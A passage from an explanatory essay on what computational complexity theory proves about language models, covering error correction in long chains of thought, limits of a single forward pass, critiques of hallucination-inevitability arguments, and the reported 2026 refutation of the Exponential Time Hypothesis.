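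Schaeffer and colleagues used the same formula for ten-token answers. It works fairly well for a sum that a model has to answer at once, because a wrong digit stays wrong. In a long chain of thought, however, a model can detect and correct an earlier mistake. Suppose it still makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects some of those mistakes.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
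|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The model in the last row makes as many mistakes as the one in the first. It succeeds because it corrects all but a few of them, like the pinball player who catches the ball before the error has grown. The table leaves out the extra steps needed for the corrections, but at these rates there would be few.

An external check on the model's result also helps. Programmers and language models can both test software by running it. If a single attempt has a 37% chance of success and the tests reliably recognise a working program, ten independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one.

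Results on long tasks partly fit LeCun's formula. Landgrebe and Smith report that the leading models solved roughly 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, and if each were equivalent to four SWE-bench Verified tasks in a row, the formula would predict a success rate of 0.7⁴, or 24%. We can't tell how much of the gap is due to length, because the new tasks are also harder and the models were less likely to have seen the solutions.

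But the formula sets no fixed limit, because the rate of fatal mistakes can fall. Suppose that solving a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem takes 10,000 tokens. If 1% of tokens were fatal mistakes, a model would practically never succeed. The best model of July 2025 solved 3 of 48 problems, which would mean one fatal mistake in about 3,600 tokens. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41, which would mean one in about 400,000.

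This comparison is rough, since the earlier model probably failed on some problems because it lacked the right idea. But newer models are unlikely to write hundreds of thousands of tokens without a mistake. Their chains of thought often contain false starts that they later abandon, so most mistakes evidently don't prevent a correct answer.

The assumption that mistakes are independent can also fail in the other direction. A model continues from the text it has already written, so one unnoticed mistake can lead to more. Mistakes are hardest to repair when the model can't check its work. If it has misunderstood what a customer wants, its program may still pass every test it runs, and each further step will build on the misunderstanding until the customer sees the result.

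## What computational complexity theory proves about language models

Computational complexity theory contains proofs about the limits of language models. These proofs concern precisely defined problems, and each depends on assumptions that people often leave out when they repeat the result. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof that intelligence is beyond computers.

Most of these proofs give worst-case bounds, which describe the hardest input of each length. A method can be slow in the worst case and still be fast on nearly every input that matters in practice. The bounds also describe how work grows as inputs get longer, and they usually ignore constant factors. Theorists write O(n²) for work that is at most some constant times n² when n is large, whether the constant is 3 or 3 trillion.

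Many bounds are also conditional, because proving that a problem is hard means ruling out every possible method. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300, but nobody has proved that none exists. This problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The P versus NP question, which remains open, is whether a computer can also solve every problem in NP quickly. Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that nobody has shown, for any problem in NP, that the number of logic gates required grows faster than in proportion to the length of the input.

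Theorists therefore either assume a conjecture and work out what follows, or study restricted kinds of computation. A single forward pass of a language model is restricted enough for them to prove something about it.

### The fixed budget of a forward pass

The amount of computation in a forward pass depends on the length of the prompt but not on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured this with a Llama model of about 3.2 billion parameters. Any 17-token prompt took 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it asked about renewable energy or the solution to an equation. Nearly all of these operations come from one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is 2 × 3.2 billion × 17, or about 109 billion.

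The order of the operations matters as well as their number. The computer can do most of the work within a layer in parallel, but it has to finish each layer before starting the next. A pass can therefore include an enormous number of operations, but not many in sequence.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit on a single transformer layer's ability to compose two functions, as in finding someone's grandparent in a family tree. Suppose a prompt lists everybody's father and mother, followed by the question "Who is the mother of Ann's father?" Each attention head computes a weighted average of information from the other tokens. In a single layer, the weights can't depend on who Ann's father is, because the layer hasn't computed that yet. The information a head collects from the list of mothers must therefore cover every man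 who might be Ann's father.

The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits must pass between two parties who each hold part of the input. A list of mothers for n people can contain about n log₂ n bits. If a layer has H heads that each pass on d numbers of p bits, plus one number for computing the average, it can carry at most

H(d + 1)p

bits. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, that is 66,048 bits, which is enough for about 5,300 people. With a longer list, the layer must get some questions wrong.

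This result doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it doesn't apply to models with a second layer, because the first layer can find Ann's father and the second can look up his mother. Peng and colleagues also give examples of models that failed at composition with quite small sets. Those models had many layers, so the theorem doesn't explain their failures.

### TC⁰, the class that contains a single pass

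Theorists compare a forward pass through a network with many layers to a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed depth, so the longest chain of gates from input to output stays the same length however long the input is. The number of gates can grow, but no faster than some power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, they have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

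William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ circuits can do anything a transformer can do in one pass. They assumed that the number of digits in each number the transformer uses grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, which is generous compared with the 16-bit numbers in many real models.

TC⁰ circuits can add, multiply and sort long lists of numbers. Their majority gates make a large difference on the parity problem, which is to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Chukhin recalls that fixed-depth circuits with only AND and OR gates need a number of gates that grows faster than any power of the string's length to solve it. Majority gates make the problem easy because they can count the 1s. Attention can also count, because it averages over tokens, so the many strong theorems about AND and OR circuits don't apply to transformers.

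Some simple tasks are probably outside TC⁰. Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row and a prompt lists a series of swaps, such as "swap the second and the fifth". Most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can work out the final order for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do it in a single pass once the list is long enough. TC⁰ circuits can do it with four cups. Nobody has proved the limit for five cups, and Peng and colleagues' claims about harder mathematical tasks also depend on unproved conjectures.

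### What chain of thought adds

A model can follow the cups as a person would, by writing down the new order after each swap, in a chain of thought. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so each new token requires little work. A thousand swaps take a thousand short lines, and the model gets at least one more pass for each line.

When a transformer writes out a chain of thought, each pass builds on the tokens already written, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the chain's length can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, suitable transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

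The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist but not that training would find them, a gap the minimum-circuit argument also had. It also assumes that the model has room for the whole chain and makes no mistakes in it, although errors can compound over a long text. The theorem therefore refutes a supposed impossibility but doesn't show that any actual model will succeed.

### Must a hard task produce a hallucination?

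Sikka and Sikka draw a much more pessimistic conclusion. Their argument has three steps.

1. If each token is represented by d numbers, a model needs about N²·d operations to process N tokens, because attention compares every token with every other.
2. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less.
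3. A model given a task that needs more than N²·d operations will therefore "unavoidably hallucinate", and no other model can reliably check its answer.

If a task needs at least 10¹⁵ operations and a single pass of the model performs 10¹¹, the model can't carry out the task in that pass. A correct next token would have to be a lucky guess or an answer the model learned in training.

The threshold is far too low for short prompts. The Llama model represents each token by 3,072 numbers, so N²·d is about 890,000 for 17 tokens. Sikka and Sikka's own measurement is more than 120,000 times higher, because the formula leaves out the work that depends on the number of parameters.

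The time hierarchy theorem also guarantees only that some hard problems exist. Applying it to a particular task requires showing that every method for that task is slow, but Sikka and Sikka mostly give the running time of one familiar method. They say that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, which is true of the method taught in school. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI found a method in October 2026 that needs about n^2.25 steps, and in November it proved that no method using only ordinary arithmetic can do substantially better.

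Even the school method of multiplying matrices needs far fewer than N²·d operations. A prompt containing two 100 × 100 matrices has at least 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million and N²·d is more than a trillion for the Llama model. The school method needs only a million multiplications. Sikka and Sikka compare n³ with N³, but n is the width of the matrix and N is the length of the prompt, which grows at least as fast as n². The same mistake affects their example of finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, if the prompt lists every distance.

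Another of their examples is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens. There are nᵏ such strings, so the list soon becomes too long to write out. But a model runs a new pass for each token it writes, so its total computation grows with the list until it reaches the limit on its output length. They also say that a model can't correctly count these strings. But with two tokens and a length of 20, the answer is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which takes 19 doublings to work out, starting from 2.

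Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, are an exception to the argument. Their first reason is that each pass still has the same limit, and a single step of the task may exceed it. But most long calculations can be broken into smaller steps, as with the cups, and a step that is too big for one pass can usually be divided again. Their second reason is that many tasks require far more tokens than a model may write. This is sometimes true, but it is a practical limit that depends on the model, the task and the user's budget, so it can't support a claim about what is unavoidable.

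They also accept that several models working together can "obviously" do more than one model can. A single model can also do more if it works for longer, or if it writes a program and runs it. The program's running time does not depend on how many operations the model performs per token.

Finally, a model that can't finish a calculation can respond that the task is too long instead of making up an answer. Sikka and Sikka, however, count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly.

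### The shortest route through 20 cities

In their main example of checking, Sikka and Sikka again confuse a problem with one method of solving it. An agent claims to have found the shortest round trip through n cities, and a second agent has to verify the claim. Sikka and Sikka say that without approximations or other shortcuts, the second agent must compare the route with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes. For 20 cities, that is 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

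The Held–Karp method, published in 1962, gives an exact answer with far less work. Suppose two partial routes both start in city A, visit B and C in different orders, and arrive in D. They leave the same cities still to visit from the same place, so the longer one can't be part of the shortest round trip, and we can forget it. For each set of cities S and each last city j, the method therefore keeps only the length of the best partial route:

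best(S, j) = the smallest value of best(S without j, i) + distance(i, j), over all cities i in S other than j.

There are about n × 2ⁿ combinations of a set and a last city, and each requires up to n comparisons, so the total is about n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities, that is 400 × 1,048,576, or about 4 × 10⁸. The table gives the time each method would take on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

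| Cities | Comparing every route | Held–Karp |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 20 | 1.9 years | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 140 trillion years | 16 minutes |
| 40 | 3 × 10²⁹ years | 20 days |

A model that can write a few dozen lines of code can therefore check the 20-city route almost at once. One pass of the small Llama model performs about 260 times as many operations as Held–Karp needs here, so counting operations can't rule out finding the route in a single pass. We still wouldn't expect the model to do so, because its training did not arrange those operations to solve this problem.

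With 60 cities, Held–Karp would take about 130,000 years on the same computer, and no known exact method is much faster in the worst case. But real maps are rarely the worst case, so specialised programs have found routes through tens of thousands of cities and proved that they are the shortest.

### Apple's puzzles

Sikka and Sikka also cite an experiment by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan describe it in a critical reply, *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025). The Apple team gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, each with a number N that sets the difficulty, and used simulators to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

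On easy puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on hard ones. The team suggested that this was a fundamental limit on how well reasoning scales.

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of that idea, because its difficulty comes almost entirely from its length. A player can solve it by alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move with another disk. Khan and colleagues estimate that a model uses about eight tokens per move. With 13 disks, the 8,191 moves take about 65,500 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit on a typical answer, so a model could not write out the full solution however well it reasoned.

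This doesn't explain everything the Apple team found. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models started to write shorter chains of thought, although these were still well below the length limit. Giving the models the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Khan and colleagues conclude that the models had the right method but could not carry out thousands of steps without a mistake.

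They then tested two OpenAI models on the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules. Without tools, the reasoning model o4-mini failed every nontrivial case and sometimes labelled a solvable puzzle impossible. When allowed to write and run Python programs, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved cases with up to five pairs by systematically searching the possible moves.

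With 20 pairs and a boat for four, there were too many possibilities to search. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and did not detect that its solution broke the rules. O4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the crossing, found the error and switched to a method that worked. These were individual trials, so they don't measure how often either model would succeed. They do show that the collapse was not a limit on what a model with tools can do, and that tools don't help much if the model doesn't check its work.

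### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A different argument applies however many passes a model makes. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which Sikka and Sikka cite, uses a method called diagonalisation. In outline, we number all possible language models and all possible prompts. We can number the models because each is a computer program. We then define the "correct" answer to prompt 1 as anything that model 1 does not give. The correct answer to prompt 2 is anything that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Every model is then wrong about every prompt from its own number onwards.

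The proof is valid, but it applies equally well to a pocket calculator. The list includes a program that adds numbers perfectly. The proof constructs an artificial rule under which 2 + 2 has some answer other than 4, and the program is wrong by that rule. This shows that no single program can match every computable rule, but not that a model must be wrong about the capital of France or the date of a battle.

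The definition of a hallucination also matters. Xu and colleagues count any answer that differs from the correct one, including "I don't know". Most people mean a false statement that the model presents as true, and a program can avoid those altogether. For example, a program that answers sums and declines every other question will never state a falsehood, though it would be of little use as a chatbot. A program can also respond to undecidable questions with "I don't know".

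The proofs therefore don't establish how often a model will make false statements about the things people ask. A model that is wrong once in a billion answers and one that is wrong every other time both hallucinate "inevitably". The rate depends on factors the proofs don't cover, such as how often a fact appears in the training text, whether training rewards guessing and whether the model can look things up. We can only find the rate by testing the model on real questions.

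### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Conditional limits have another weakness, which became obvious in October 2026. For years, researchers had based many of them on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a logical formula. Each clause has at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every choice for n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a method from 1985 that reduces this to about 1.618ⁿ. With 100 variables, that is about 8 × 10²⁰ steps instead of 10³⁰, but the growth is still exponential.

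The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, was the conjecture that this would always be so. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states it as the claim that, for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, covered k-SAT, which allows k variables in a clause. Under SETH, no method can keep its exponent a fixed percentage below that of exhaustive search as k grows.

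On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted both. The new algorithm solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where m is the number of clauses. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the exponent falls below cn for any constant c, however small. Anthropic published its own refutation independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. That is 14 million forward passes, so a limit on what fits into one pass says little about what a model can discover.

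The refutation doesn't settle P versus NP, because the new running time still grows much faster than any fixed power of n. It also gives no faster method for the shortest-route problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

Theorems that prove a problem is hard assuming ETH will still hold if ETH turns out to be false, but they will no longer tell us anything about the problem. Somebody may then find a fast method for it, or prove it hard from another assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues that an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, remains plausible. Computational Complexity reported in November that the theorist Bill Gasarch suggested assuming only that, for some c between 0 and 1, no method solves 3-SAT in time 2^(nᶜ).

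Replacement assumptions may also be refuted. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refutes another popular assumption with a proof produced almost entirely by AI, and lists two more that were refuted within the same few weeks. One of them concerned finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points, one of Sikka and Sikka's examples of a task that takes cubic time. Fischer does not think researchers were wrong to use such hypotheses, which mark the current limits of what people know how to compute.

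### Lower bounds on the cost of attention

Some of the results that relied on SETH were about language models. The standard way to compute attention compares every token with every other, so a prompt ten times longer takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Theorists asked whether this quadratic growth is necessary.

The time needed to compute attention depends partly on the head dimension d, the number of values an attention head uses to compare two tokens. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that takes time of about n^(2 − 1/d) for n tokens when d is a constant. With d = 2, a million tokens would take about 10⁹ steps instead of 10¹². With d = 64, a common size in real models, the saving would be only about 20%, even ignoring constant factors.

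They also proved that, under SETH, no method can do much better than n² even when d grows extremely slowly with n. Alman and Song had earlier shown that when d grows like log n, attention can be computed in nearly linear time if the numbers involved are small enough, but takes nearly quadratic time otherwise. The refutation of SETH does not affect the fast algorithms in either paper, but it removes the assumption behind the claims that nothing faster exists.

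Some of those claims may survive on a weaker assumption, which concerns the orthogonal vectors problem. As an illustration, suppose two teams have n members each, and every member has a list of busy days. The problem is to decide whether there is a pair, one from each team, who are never busy on the same day. According to a widely used conjecture, no method is much faster than checking all n² pairs, even for fairly short lists of days. SETH implies this conjecture, but not the reverse, so the conjecture could be true even if SETH is false. Chukhin notes that it is still open and that the new algorithms are not known to break it. Gupta and colleagues had already based one of their bounds for very large d on a version of this conjecture instead of SETH.

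Chukhin proved without relying on a conjecture that exhaustive search is close to the best possible method for this problem, but only for AND and OR circuits of fixed depth. Peng and colleagues' theorem about one layer, the time hierarchy theorem and the proof that TC⁰ contains a single pass don't rely on one either. All four results are certain because each covers a restricted kind of computation or leaves open which problems are hard.

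Even a fully proved quadratic bound on attention would limit only how efficiently a model can process long texts. It would not show that there are questions the model cannot answer.

### An algorithm that no computer could use

The new algorithm for 3-SAT is much better than exhaustive search in theory, but its advantage appears only for extremely large inputs. If we ignore the hidden constant and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent in its running time is still 0.75n for 2⁶⁴ variables and 0.5n for 2²⁵⁶, which is more variables than any computer could ever store.

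The algorithm stops being an exhaustive search only at even larger sizes, which Szeider worked out from the original paper's settings in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026). The version in the main text tries every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, and a version in the appendix does so for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Both thresholds far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 2²⁶⁶. The algorithm that refuted one of the field's central hypotheses is therefore an exhaustive search on any formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

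Engineers routinely solve formulas with many thousands of variables using conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, the program identifies which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Basic CDCL provably takes exponential time on some simple formulas, such as one stating that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing. But Computational Complexity predicts that the new algorithm will never beat CDCL in practice, because the formulas engineers want to solve seldom resemble the pigeon example.
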